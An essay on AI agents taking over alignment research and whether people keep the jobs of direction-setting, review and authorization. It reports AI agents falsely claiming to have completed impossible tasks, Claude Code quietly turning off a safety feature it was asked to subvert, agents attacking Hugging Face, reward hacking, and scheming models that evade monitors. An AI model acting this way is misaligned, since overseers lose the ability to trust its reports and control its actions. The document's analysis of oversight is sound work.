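# Directing and reviewing AI-generated alignment research as a human job

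## How alignment research is done and what AI agents now do of it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend, and on checking that they do. For most of the field's history, people picked the problems, wrote the code, ran the experiments and argued over what the results meant. During 2025 and 2026, AI agents took over much of the coding and running of experiments. An agent here is a language model that can run code, use other software and work through a long series of steps without a person typing each instruction. People still do most of the work of deciding what the agents should investigate and which of their results to believe. Some researchers expect this work to become the profession, others expect it to last only until agents can do it too, and some doubt that people can judge the results reliably.

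### One project from start to finish

Coding agents sometimes claim to have completed tasks that they cannot complete. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites a test by OpenAI in which its model GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success on impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Suppose an alignment team wants to reduce that rate.

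By then the team has already chosen to study false completion reports instead of, say, flattery or models that behave well only when they detect a test. False completion reports are easy to provoke, which makes them convenient to study, but a model that reports a task done too early may have little in common with one that conceals a plan. Researchers can only guess whether progress on the first problem reveals much about the second, and good researchers guess differently. Choosing the concern is therefore a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria for success, on which competent experts may disagree. The opposite is a crisp task, where people can check success and experts agree. Bowkis and colleagues take the distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike and treat it as a spectrum.

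Next the team needs a question that an experiment can answer. One candidate is whether training a model on examples of admitted failure lowers the rate of false reports on impossible tasks without making the model give up on possible ones. The team can measure both effects, but it really wants to know how the model will behave when it does important work and nobody is checking. No one can safely find that out by putting a powerful model where it could do serious harm and watching. So alignment researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests, small models that they have deliberately made misaligned, and probes that read a model's internal states. Choosing the proxy is also a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues see this need for proxies as the main difference from research on making models more capable, where the quantity of interest is usually easy to measure and researchers can tell fairly quickly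 from a benchmark score whether an idea worked.

Building and running the experiment is the stage that looks most like engineering. A researcher builds a few hundred coding tasks, checks that half of them have no solution, and trains one copy of the model on admissions of failure and another on neutral text for comparison. The researcher then runs both copies and has a grading program label each final report true or false. Some tasks stay out of the training data as a held-out benchmark, to test whether an improvement carries over. Most of this work has clear success criteria, such as whether the code runs, and agents are very good at work of that kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which each of its new Claude models has to speed up a small training program while still passing fixed correctness checks. By April 2026 the best model averaged about 52 times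 the starting speed. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times the starting speed.

Even the crisp stage involves judgement, though. Bowkis and colleagues list the small decisions in an apparently mechanical search for bad behaviour: which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test environment, how to read a given transcript, and how to present the result. If every impossible task in the deception experiment is impossible for the same reason, such as two contradictory tests, the model may simply learn to spot contradictory tests.

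If false reports fall from 29% to 4%, the model may have become more honest. It may also have learned to recognise this family of tasks and be unchanged elsewhere, or its reports may have become too vague for the grading program to label false. The held-out tasks help test the second explanation, and reading transcripts helps test the third. Researchers must still judge whether the result carries over from a few hundred small coding tasks to months of unsupervised work, and their judgements may not just differ but be wrong in a consistent direction. Fuzzy tasks like this are hard to supervise, so a reviewer's approval does not show that the work is correct.

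Finally, someone has to combine this result with all the other evidence into an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement of how likely an AI system is to be dangerously misaligned. The assessment can be a long formal document or one person's considered opinion. Bowkis and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a calibrated probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

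An example with invented numbers shows why this stage is hard even when every earlier stage went well. Suppose the team puts the chance that a new model is scheming at 20% before running three tests. A model that is not scheming always passes, and a scheming model passes each test with probability 0.1. If the tests fail independently, a scheming model passes all three with probability 0.001, so three passes lower the estimate to 0.2 × 0.001 / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8), or about 0.025%. If the tests share one blind spot, so that a scheming model that passes one passes all, the estimate drops only to 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2.4%, which is roughly a hundred times higher from the same three correct results. The team has to judge how far the tests overlap, because none of its experiments settles that.

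### Direction-setting, review and authorization

Such a project involves three human functions, which can be separated more easily than one might expect. One is direction-setting, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines as deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. In the deception project, that covers choosing the concern, wording the question and deciding to try admissions of failure before some other remedy. People who do it well have what researchers call research taste, the ability to tell in advance which questions and approaches are worth the effort.

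Review means judging whether research is correct, what it shows and whether to rely on it. Pistillo and colleagues also use the word for monitoring agents for harmful behaviour, and they note that most public data are about monitoring. The two jobs call for different people. Scanning a transcript for signs that an agent tried to leave its sandbox doesn't show whether the fall to 4% was real.

Authorization means approving a step whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as a large training run, a deployment or a loosening of oversight. Here it would mean deciding to use the new training method on the company's next flagship model. The executive who signs may never have looked at the experiments, in which case the quality of the decision depends on whoever reviewed them.

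### How much of the work agents do

The scale commonly used to describe how much of a task AI does comes from the research group Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the task, to AL5, where AI does all of it without human involvement. AL3 and AL4 are the levels that matter at present. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the task under close direction while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output.

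In the deception project, a researcher working at AL3 asks an agent for the task generator, checks it, asks for the training script, checks that, and assembles the experiment herself. At AL4, she asks whether training on admissions of failure reduces false reports, and the agent returns a finished study. At AL5, the agent would notice the false reports in the company's logs, decide they mattered, find a remedy, and put it into the product.

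Anthropic published its position on this scale in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or above. Anthropic found that none of the areas it measured was at AL5. The company calls its index a prototype and built it from internal records, including Slack messages, so the result depends on how it divided the work into tasks and rated each one. The share of merged code that Claude writes is a cruder measure, and it has risen similarly. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, and Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying the share was above 90% in November.

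The 26% is compatible with people setting every direction, because AL4 work begins with a request from a person. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, people at AL4 probably no longer make the small decisions on the way to the goal, which in alignment work include those about environments and transcripts described above.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said that people still set the priorities, choose which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. OpenAI also sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone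 on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that use grew across the phases but high-level planning remained rare.

The most informative number in OpenAI's account is the share of its agents' successful runs that needed human help. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those runs over the previous six months needed at least one intervention, according to the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. That figure excludes failed runs, so fewer than half of all attempts at these tasks succeeded without help. A six-month average also lags behind the newest models, so the position in September may have been better. Still, "intern" seems a fair word for a system that needs someone nearby. In November OpenAI published success rates by type of task but not automation levels, so the two companies still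 can't be compared directly.

### An outside look, with most of the evidence blacked out

Companies reported all these figures about themselves. The best check on them is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and saw figures on model training, computing power and the results of unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). The ratio was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

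METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but stressed that this share is very uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly through AI assistance, not fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without it. METR gave those informal polls very little weight. The gap between 12 and the company-wide figure of 2 suggests it was right to, since people can finish their own tasks far sooner while the company as a whole waits on something else.

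Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He defended them by saying the details would show other developers how to go faster. He also interpreted METR's conclusion as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which fits both companies' claim that people still set the direction.

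These numbers cover AI research and development in general, not alignment research specifically, and the Anthropic index that METR used measures progress on tasks that are easy to verify. Since alignment research has more fuzzy tasks, one would expect agents to lead a smaller share of it. However, a figure from Anthropic suggests that safety teams may rely on agents more than their colleagues do. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research. One week of records is not conclusive, partly because compute is a poor measure of who made the decisions. At least one study shows that agents can do almost all of the middle of an alignment project. In that study, which Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose a safety problem and a scoring rule,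 and Claude agents designed every experiment.

### A new task, or what remains of an old one

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo analyse automation by task instead of by job. Machines take over some tasks and reduce the demand for people in them. New tasks also appear in which people have the advantage, and these raise demand for labour again, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Computers, for instance, ended most clerical calculation and created work for programmers. The advantage is comparative, so people can keep a task that AI does better, as long as AI's lead is larger in other tasks and there is not enough computing power to do everything.

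Directing AI researchers does not automatically count as a new task in this sense. If choosing questions and interpreting results used to take a tenth of a researcher's time on a project, and agents now do the rest almost instantly, she can run ten projects instead of one and spend all day choosing and interpreting. Her day has changed, but senior researchers have always done both tasks, and once agents learn them she has no other work to move to. Anthropic describes its own situation in roughly these terms, writing that the human role is narrowing at each step of development and that research taste and judgement are an area of human advantage "for now".

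Reinstatement would require work that nobody needed to do when people ran the experiments, and that grows as agents do more. One candidate is designing scores that are hard to game. An agent that tries thousands of training variants against the false-report score will probably find a shortcut that raises the score without serving its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Preventing this is harder than designing a score for a few careful colleagues. Another candidate is estimating how much independent evidence a set of studies provides, because forty studies by copies of one model are not forty independent studies. A third comes from Pistillo and colleagues, who propose that companies plant known flaws in agents' work to measure how many get past their monitors and reviewers. Someone would have to design and place those flaws.

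People would also have to keep their advantage in such tasks long enough to make learning them worthwhile. In most occupations, that depends only on who does the work better or more cheaply. In alignment, independence also matters, because an agent that checks another model for deception may itself be deceptive, and may share training data and blind spots with that model. An independent human judgement can therefore be useful even from someone less able than the agent. This gives people a more secure role in review and authorization than in direction-setting, provided they form their own view rather than simply passing on the agents' recommendations.

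## The view that safety researchers become managers of AI researchers

Some people in the field expect safety researchers to spend most of their time choosing questions for AI agents and judging the answers, much as the head of a university laboratory does with junior colleagues. David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026) makes the most explicit argument for this. He wrote the note to work out what his own team should do and what funders should pay for, and he holds several of its recommendations at low confidence.

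### Africa's argument

Africa names five properties that determine how soon AI takes over a research task: how easily someone can check the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields it draws on. These properties tend to occur together, which lets him sort research into four kinds.

| Kind of work | Example from alignment | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
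|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Building an oversight protocol from a written specification | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) | Steady gains, probably slower in theory than in experiments |
| Formalization | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | People become perhaps twice as productive, with no step change within 18 months |
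| Strategic judgement | Deciding which threats the field should study | AI helps at the margins |

His main evidence that execution is requiring less human effort is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. He put it at about 14.5 hours, though he noted that a colleague thought this was too high. He calculated that it would reach four to five days by April 2027 if it doubled every 129 days. He seems to have counted 24-hour days, so this is more like two to three weeks of working time. His conclusion that agents will handle week-long tasks by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle, may therefore be too cautious about execution.

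Open-ended technical work is harder to hand over to AI. Africa's example is Google DeepMind's research on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The team was strong and had access to automation, but it still met problems that were hard to foresee, such as juries whose verdicts were too correlated.

Formalization means turning a vague concern into a precise question that someone can answer. Africa writes that "this is where most of our agendas are actually bottlenecked." Three of the five explicitly say they have not found the right crisp questions. An agent can suggest twenty formalizations in an afternoon, but in his view a person still has to decide which, if any, captures the concern. He doesn't expect that to change much before about September 2027. He suspects that strategic judgement will remain a human job longest, because it draws on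 technical, empirical, philosophical and institutional knowledge at once.

Africa infers from this that good judgement becomes more valuable as execution gets easier. A researcher who picks a worthwhile experiment one time in three, instead of one in six, gets an extra half a useful result a year if she can run three experiments, and an extra fifty if she can run three hundred. The inference is weaker if the benefits of judgement and execution add instead of multiplying. Africa therefore wants funders to stop paying for implementation capacity and to invest in researchers with good judgement and in tools that let them use agents well. He thinks his own team should concentrate on formalization and strategy.

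### Two ways to make one concern precise

The argument depends heavily on formalization being hard to delegate. An example with invented numbers shows why it might be. In the deception project described earlier, the concern is that a model reports success when it knows it has failed. The obvious measure is the share of impossible tasks on which the model reports success.

Suppose a team gives two models 100 impossible coding tasks each, so the tests always fail. Model A runs the tests on 40 tasks and reports success on 2 of them. It also reports success on 27 of the 60 tasks where it never runs the tests. Model B runs the tests on 90 tasks and reports success on 9 of them, and on 1 of the other 10. A's overall rate of false reports is much worse, at 29% against 10%, but nearly all of its false reports come from not checking. The overall rate is a poor measure of deception because it also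 counts carelessness.

A better formalization counts only the tasks on which the model ran the tests and they failed, and measures how often it claimed success anyway. A now scores 2 out of 40, or 5%, and B scores 9 out of 90, or 10%. This reverses the ranking. It also reverses the advice to the team, because an instruction to run the tests would probably fix most of A's false reports but hardly any of B's. The measure works only as long as nobody trains a model against it. A model that developers reward for a low score could learn not to run the tests, and its false reports would then go uncounted.

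An agent could write the code for either measure in minutes, and both would run without errors. But someone would prefer the second only if they remembered why the team worried about false reports.

Prolific, a company that sells data from human participants, describes a real case of the same problem. An agent loop optimised a score meant to represent human taste. But the score was based on preference labels from GPT-4, so past a certain point a higher score mostly meant a closer resemblance to GPT-4. The loop kept raising the score efficiently, and it was a researcher who, with a single prompt, questioned whether the score was the right target. Prolific has a commercial interest in the value of human judgement, so its account calls for some caution, but the fault in the labels would have misled any process that trusted the score.

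### The same view at Anthropic and Resolution

Researchers who build the agents have made a similar case. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who ran the April 2026 study in which Claude agents designed every experiment, write that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They add that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is taken from "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment." On this view, giving well-specified problems to agents leaves researchers more time for those bets.

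In June, Anthropic applied the idea to the whole company as one of three possible futures. Progress could stall, AI systems could come to build their own successors, or AI could do most of the development work while "humans continue to set research directions and judge results." Anthropic thinks its evidence points towards the third, in which people would also work with AI to build the systems that check whether AI output can be trusted. It adds that its staff already have many more ideas, tools and initiatives than they can pursue, as one would expect if choosing among them had become what limits the work.

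Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or 100,000. If projects stayed the same size, one that used to take a researcher a year, or about 2,000 hours, would get 20 hours of human attention in the first case and 2 hours in the second. A researcher with 20 hours could choose a question carefully and read much of the evidence, while with 2 hours their role would be closer to approving a summary.

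Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus, is trying to work this way. It plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments, to use agents heavily for both, and to "organize ourselves around leveraging the research taste of humans." A handful of research directors will have substantial freedom over their own areas. The founders suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, which is close to Africa's point about formalization. They expect to hire experienced researchers and don't currently plan to recruit people who need substantial mentorship. They concede that when taste guides the work, some mistakes will be very hard to catch.

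In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it Coefficient's biggest technical AI safety grant so far, according to Pirate Wires (2026). A large funder evidently finds the approach plausible. But Resolution isn't independent support for Africa's forecast, because he now works there as a research scientist, according to *David Demitri Africa*, a profile from the research training programme MATS.

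### What the manager needs to see

None of this helps if researchers cannot tell what their agents did. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda posted in June 2026, addresses that problem. Its author distinguishes it from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI work they could not judge well unaided. The author describes the researchers here as "blindfolded" because they have the taste and background knowledge that the agents lack but cannot see where to apply it.

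How hard it is to review agents' work depends on the kind of research. Lowering the rate of false reports on a fixed set of tasks is a well-defined goal, so a researcher can learn a lot by checking the final result. Finding out why a model makes false reports has no clear endpoint. Agents may follow dozens of lines of inquiry, and a single early mistake can invalidate all the work that depends on it. The researcher then needs to know which decisions the agents made and why, which approaches they abandoned or never tried, whether they kept to the original question, and whether they took shortcuts or misreported anything.

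The author wants research on how to record agents' work reliably and redirect it, how to design displays that people can understand, and which concepts and habits help researchers manage agents. This would include user studies, and one open question is how many agents one researcher can manage well. The author also objects to Anthropic's description of human review as a coming bottleneck, because it presents people as inspectors of finished work and because companies tend to remove their bottlenecks.

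An incident from the author's own research shows how easily a manager can lose track of what an agent has done. The author asked Claude Code to find ways of subverting a safety feature called auto mode, and it reported success. Several exchanges later, the author grew suspicious, searched the long conversation history and found that Claude had simply turned the feature off. The author also noticed a habit of accepting one of the agent's suggested next steps instead of typing a new one. A researcher who does that every time ends up letting the agent set the direction of the research without having decided to.

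### A week in the job

The requirements in these sources suggest what a working week would look like, though the sources don't describe one. Suppose a researcher manages several groups of agents on the deception project.

The researcher first decides what the agents should work on. They have drafted twenty definitions of a knowingly false report. She throws out those that count honest mistakes, picks two, and writes a brief for each that states the concern, the result that would prove her wrong, and the files the agents may not change. She also divides the computing budget between lines of work, giving very little to some that look reasonable.

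In the middle of the week she mostly reads. She can't get through every transcript, so she reads the agents' log of decisions, a map of the branches they tried and dropped, the raw figures, and a sample of full transcripts. One group proposes repeating its experiment on a much larger model. She refuses, because nobody yet understands the result on the small one. A commenter on the agenda, who uses agents to study the internal workings of models, says this push towards scale is a common fault. The commenter has to send agents back to the project's documentation roughly 25% of the time, because they revert to standard techniques, and finds it helps to have them report only data, without interpretation. *Agentic AI in Research*, guidance from Harvard's Kempner Institute, also has the person review and steer between stages of a project instead of waiting for the end.

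By Friday she has to decide which results her team will rely on, which ones a model from another company should check, and which lines of research to end. If a training method looks good enough for the company's next flagship model, she writes the recommendation to the executive who will authorize its use. Under the Kempner Institute's guidance, the researcher is accountable for the work regardless of who ran it.

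Another commenter compares this role to editing a leading journal. An editor influences many research groups through calls for papers and rejections, and uses signals to decide which work to read closely. This comparison seems better than the one with a laboratory head, because a laboratory head usually knows her students well enough to guess where they cut corners. The commenter adds that it is "quite … tough" to ask a researcher to become an editor, and warns against signals that pick out only misbehaviour, because an odd result may also be the start of a discovery.

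### What the view depends on

This view depends on human judgement staying scarce, and Africa admits that his evidence for this is limited. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalization "thin" and asks readers to send him benchmarks, and his case on strategic judgement rests mostly on what the AI companies had not yet claimed. He also takes seriously the possibility that taste is just good reasoning plus a large search, in which case AI could acquire it suddenly. Better ways of checking claims about alignment would also make human judgement less scarce, because they would make formalization more like ordinary technical work.

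Strategic judgement might also matter less than he thinks. Africa cites the researcher Joe Carlsmith's view that people could verify the case for a system's safety through independent lines of evidence. If so, the job is mainly to assemble and weigh many smaller results. That makes it easier to hand over, but someone still has to establish that the lines of evidence are independent.

Some evidence suggests that agents stick to familiar ideas. In later experiments by Anthropic, 98% of the methods that agents proposed to reduce sycophancy used the same published technique. That may show a lack of imagination, or the technique may have been the best one available.

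No one appears to have published a reply to Africa's note. The closest thing is an exchange in the comments on *Human-Guided Agentic Research*. Its author had argued that people should keep checking even agents with good taste, since nobody would leave a human researcher unchecked for months. A commenter replied that agents with good taste and faithful aims would need no special tools for human guidance. The author answered that any agent building tools to keep people involved would still need research on what works, but conceded that the case weakens if agents become as capable and well aligned as people. The author doubts this will happen soon, or that anyone could currently tell if it had. The commenter also warned that tools built around the faults of current models tend not to last.

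People must also be able to exercise their judgement fast enough to keep up with the agents. According to the agenda, researchers already struggle to manage a handful of agents, and *Agentic Auto-Research is Fuzz Testing* (2026) starts from the observation that agents can generate experiments faster than researchers can validate them. A manager who has good judgement but can read only a tenth of the results will end up trusting summaries written by the agents.

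Africa's 18-month forecast must also hold, and the evidence since March is mixed. OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with tasks of a single working day or less, so execution has not clearly improved faster than he predicted. AI progress in mathematics has been much faster. Africa cited a best score of 37.5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In September, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Those problems come already formalized, so the result doesn't contradict his central claim, but it suggests that forecasts of this kind can become outdated within six months.

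Eighteen months is shorter than most doctorates, so even if he is exactly right, his advice is much more useful to funders and to researchers who already have good judgement than to someone deciding now whether to spend years acquiring it.

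## The view that the directing job is temporary

Some researchers expect people to direct agents for now and agents to take over the directing later. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, sets out such a plan in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Under his plan, researchers who direct agents help build the model that would replace them. He thinks this model has to be as good as they are at alignment research, and they have to trust it to do that research well. People don't have to work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because the model could solve any remaining problems that people could have solved.

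Leike thinks such a model is close. During 2025, Claude took over writing almost all of the research code and reading most of the transcripts. Claude models since Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, have also passed the Anthropic alignment team's brainstorming interview. Leike expects small improvements to existing models to provide the abilities that are still missing. The team's managers valued the help they were getting more modestly. In an informal poll in late 2025, they were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

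Leike accepts that taste could become the bottleneck, because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably. He suggests training models on examples of good taste. He also suggests letting models try many ideas, including ones a good researcher would dismiss, then filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments many times.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn research judgement from examples. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested models on management research pitches at four levels of quality. Eleven leading models did barely better than chance. Gong and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on journals' publication decisions gained a judgement that neither the leading models nor human experts had. But publication decisions show what editors liked, which may not be what later proved useful. Alignment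 also has far fewer recorded decisions to learn from. The first benchmark of how well models judge AI safety proposals, which Baig, Joren and Benton introduced in *TASTE*, has only 92 comparisons. A company could collect more by recording its own researchers' choices, but its models would then also learn those researchers' mistakes.

### When many trials can replace good choices

Trying many ideas can make up for poor taste, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a team needs one training method that stops a model from falsely reporting that it has completed a task. A researcher with good taste proposes ideas that work 20% of the time, and an agent with poor taste proposes ideas that work 2% of the time. If the team can run ten experiments, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one working method among the researcher's ideas and an 18% chance among the agent's. If it can run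 300, the agent's chance rises to 99.8%, and the researcher's advantage almost disappears.

This seems to contradict Africa's argument that cheap experiments make good judgement more valuable. Which of them is right depends on how many working methods the team needs. In 300 experiments, the researcher would still find about 60 and the agent about 6. Her judgement is therefore worth more than before if every extra method helps, but almost nothing if the team needs only one.

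The calculation assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. Agents that keep proposing variations on one published technique, as Anthropic's did for sycophancy, may get only a few independent tries out of 300.

The team also has to recognise the methods that work. Suppose its test passes every working method and, by chance, 5% of the others. The agent's 300 ideas then produce about 21 passes, of which only 6 are real. Running the test twice more would remove nearly all of the 15 false passes, which is why replication matters so much to Leike's proposal. However, repetition only removes errors due to chance. If those 15 methods passed because they made the model's reports too vague for the grading program to mark as false, they would pass every time. A closely related model that repeated the work might also make the same mistakes, as a commenter on Leike's essay points out. A flaw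 in the test would do much less damage to the researcher's results, because more of the researcher's ideas were good to begin with. They would give about 72 passes, of which 60 are real.

The value of a researcher's judgment also depends on what experiments cost. On average, the agent needs 50 experiments to find one working method and the researcher needs 5. Her better choices save 45 experiments, which comes to $900 at $20 each, perhaps less than her time costs, but $45 million at $1 million each. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines experimental taste by this kind of saving, so someone who reaches an expert's score with half the computing power has twice the expert's taste. The best model in the paper beat the expert baseline, though on tasks designed to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback.

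Slow experiments cause a similar problem, and more computers don't always solve it. Jaffe and Sherburn note that running experiments one after another gives a researcher more chances to learn from the results than running them all at once. If each experiment takes a month and builds on the one before, 50 of them take more than four years.

Trying many ideas is least useful when nobody can measure success. Leike thinks alignment researchers can already measure progress in several areas. In automated auditing, for instance, one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges what happens. Researchers also measure how far a training method closes the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model. For other areas, he suggests writing a scoring guide, optimising against it and revising it until it is hard for agents to game.

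These measures leave out some of the most important questions. Researchers need the correct answers to calculate how much of the gap a method closes, and nobody has those answers for the problems that worry them most. Leike calls auditing the best available measure of alignment but a very imperfect one. He also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks researchers have labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that rely on it add little.

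Leike argues that even if these remedies fail, automating the engineering would let people get far more done, because decisions based on taste take up only a very small part of the time his field spends on research. That is true, but people would still have the manager's job described in the previous section. Those decisions can also determine how valuable the rest of the work is, even though they take little time.

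### Taste as one more capability

Models may acquire taste as they improve. Anthropic suggests it could be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then get good at, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The comparison is encouraging but not very close. Developers can easily see whether a model has improved at explaining jokes, because a person can tell in seconds whether an explanation is right, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good one.

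Anthropic adds that models may not need much taste. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026) makes the same argument in *Import AI 455*. He doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he expects it to be able to improve itself without them, though more slowly. Researchers can already use automated search to make some choices that seem to need intuition, such as which settings of an experiment to vary. Clark also co-wrote the Anthropic piece, so the two sources are not independent.

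The argument is stronger for making models more capable than for making them safe, because developers may see nothing to fix in a larger model that has learned to hide its aims. Clark himself warns that small errors could compound when models help build their successors. An alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate per generation would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and 61% after 500. Whoever directs alignment research has to look for faults before they become visible, a skill they wouldn't learn from scaling up models and repairing what breaks.

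Anthropic also considers the possibility that great research judgement would need a new kind of model, not just more data and computing power. It thinks this unlikely, because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. But that trend is weak evidence about the parts of judgement that nobody can measure yet.

People may also lose some of their advantage even if models stop improving, because the job could weaken the taste it depends on. According to *Research is exploration*, an essay on how researchers learn, taste comes from experience of experiments and goes out of date as the field changes. If agents run nearly all the experiments, they (or the models trained on their records) could get most of that experience. A director who sees only summaries would rely on taste she developed when the field was different.

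### The pressure to remove the human step

Companies may let agents set research direction before agents are as good at it as people. Suppose a project takes 90 hours of execution and 10 hours of human choosing and judging. Removing the human hours would save a tenth of the time. Once agents cut execution to one hour, removing the same 10 hours would make the project 11 times faster. A company might accept worse choices for that speedup, particularly if its agents can run many more experiments and discard the failures.

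Pistillo and colleagues make this argument about AI development as a whole in their November report for Apollo Research. They use "Handoff" for the transfer of AI research and development, including the decisions, to agents. Each step a company automates gives it more reason to automate the remaining human steps. Competition adds to this pressure, because companies expect that an early lead could last once models help build their successors. The report cites Anthropic's finding that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person.

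That figure doesn't mean the work would go five times faster without people. A session can wait with little loss while the person who started it works on several others, and computing power also limits how much work gets done. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. That would weaken the pressure to do without people, because a company short of computing power loses more from a badly chosen experiment and has more reason to wait for someone who chooses well.

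Companies respond to slow human steps by automating them. At Anthropic, where human code review has become a bottleneck, Claude now reviews proposed changes before they merge. Direction-setting is less automated. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies have delegated decision-making less than any other part of AI development. They forecast that this will soon change, and they see early signs in agents' growing ability to propose experiments.

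### What the target dates refer to

Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect Handoff to be complete between 2027 and 2028. In their definition, agents then have both the ability and the authority to develop their successors, with no person directing, executing, reviewing or authorizing anything. Neither of the two sources they cite for the dates describes a handoff this complete.

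In a May 2026 essay, Clark gave a probability of more than 60% that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He put the chance at 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. This is his personal forecast of what AI will be able to do, not a company's plan to let AI do it. He expects the first demonstration to use a less advanced model, since the most advanced ones cost far more and take many people to build.

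OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, so it would take over at least part of the directing job. But OpenAI wants the system to work "under human supervision", so people would still review its work and authorize its use. By its own measurements, OpenAI reached its previous target, the research intern, on time. That is some reason to take the 2028 date seriously, although a system that carries out well-defined tasks is still far from one that can choose research questions.

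### Keeping decisions human by choice

Even if agents can set research directions, companies and governments can decide not to let them. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its controls. OpenAI also says it will slow or stop development if it cannot make a system safe enough.

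Work can move around a restriction, as it did after OpenAI limited its Astra model to more secure research environments in August. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. Because the other models had started with a larger share, their rise made up for about 85% of the fall. If a company required people to choose the directions in one area of research, its agents might likewise do more in areas without such a rule.

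A company that restricts itself also risks falling behind. In an open statement reprinted by Import AI, Clark's newsletter, employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

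Governments have options short of a pause. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes 23 proposals from the think tank IFP for dealing with the risks of automating AI research. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to tell governments which decisions they will always leave to people, such as decisions about large training runs and internal deployments. They report that Anthropic is considering human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which.

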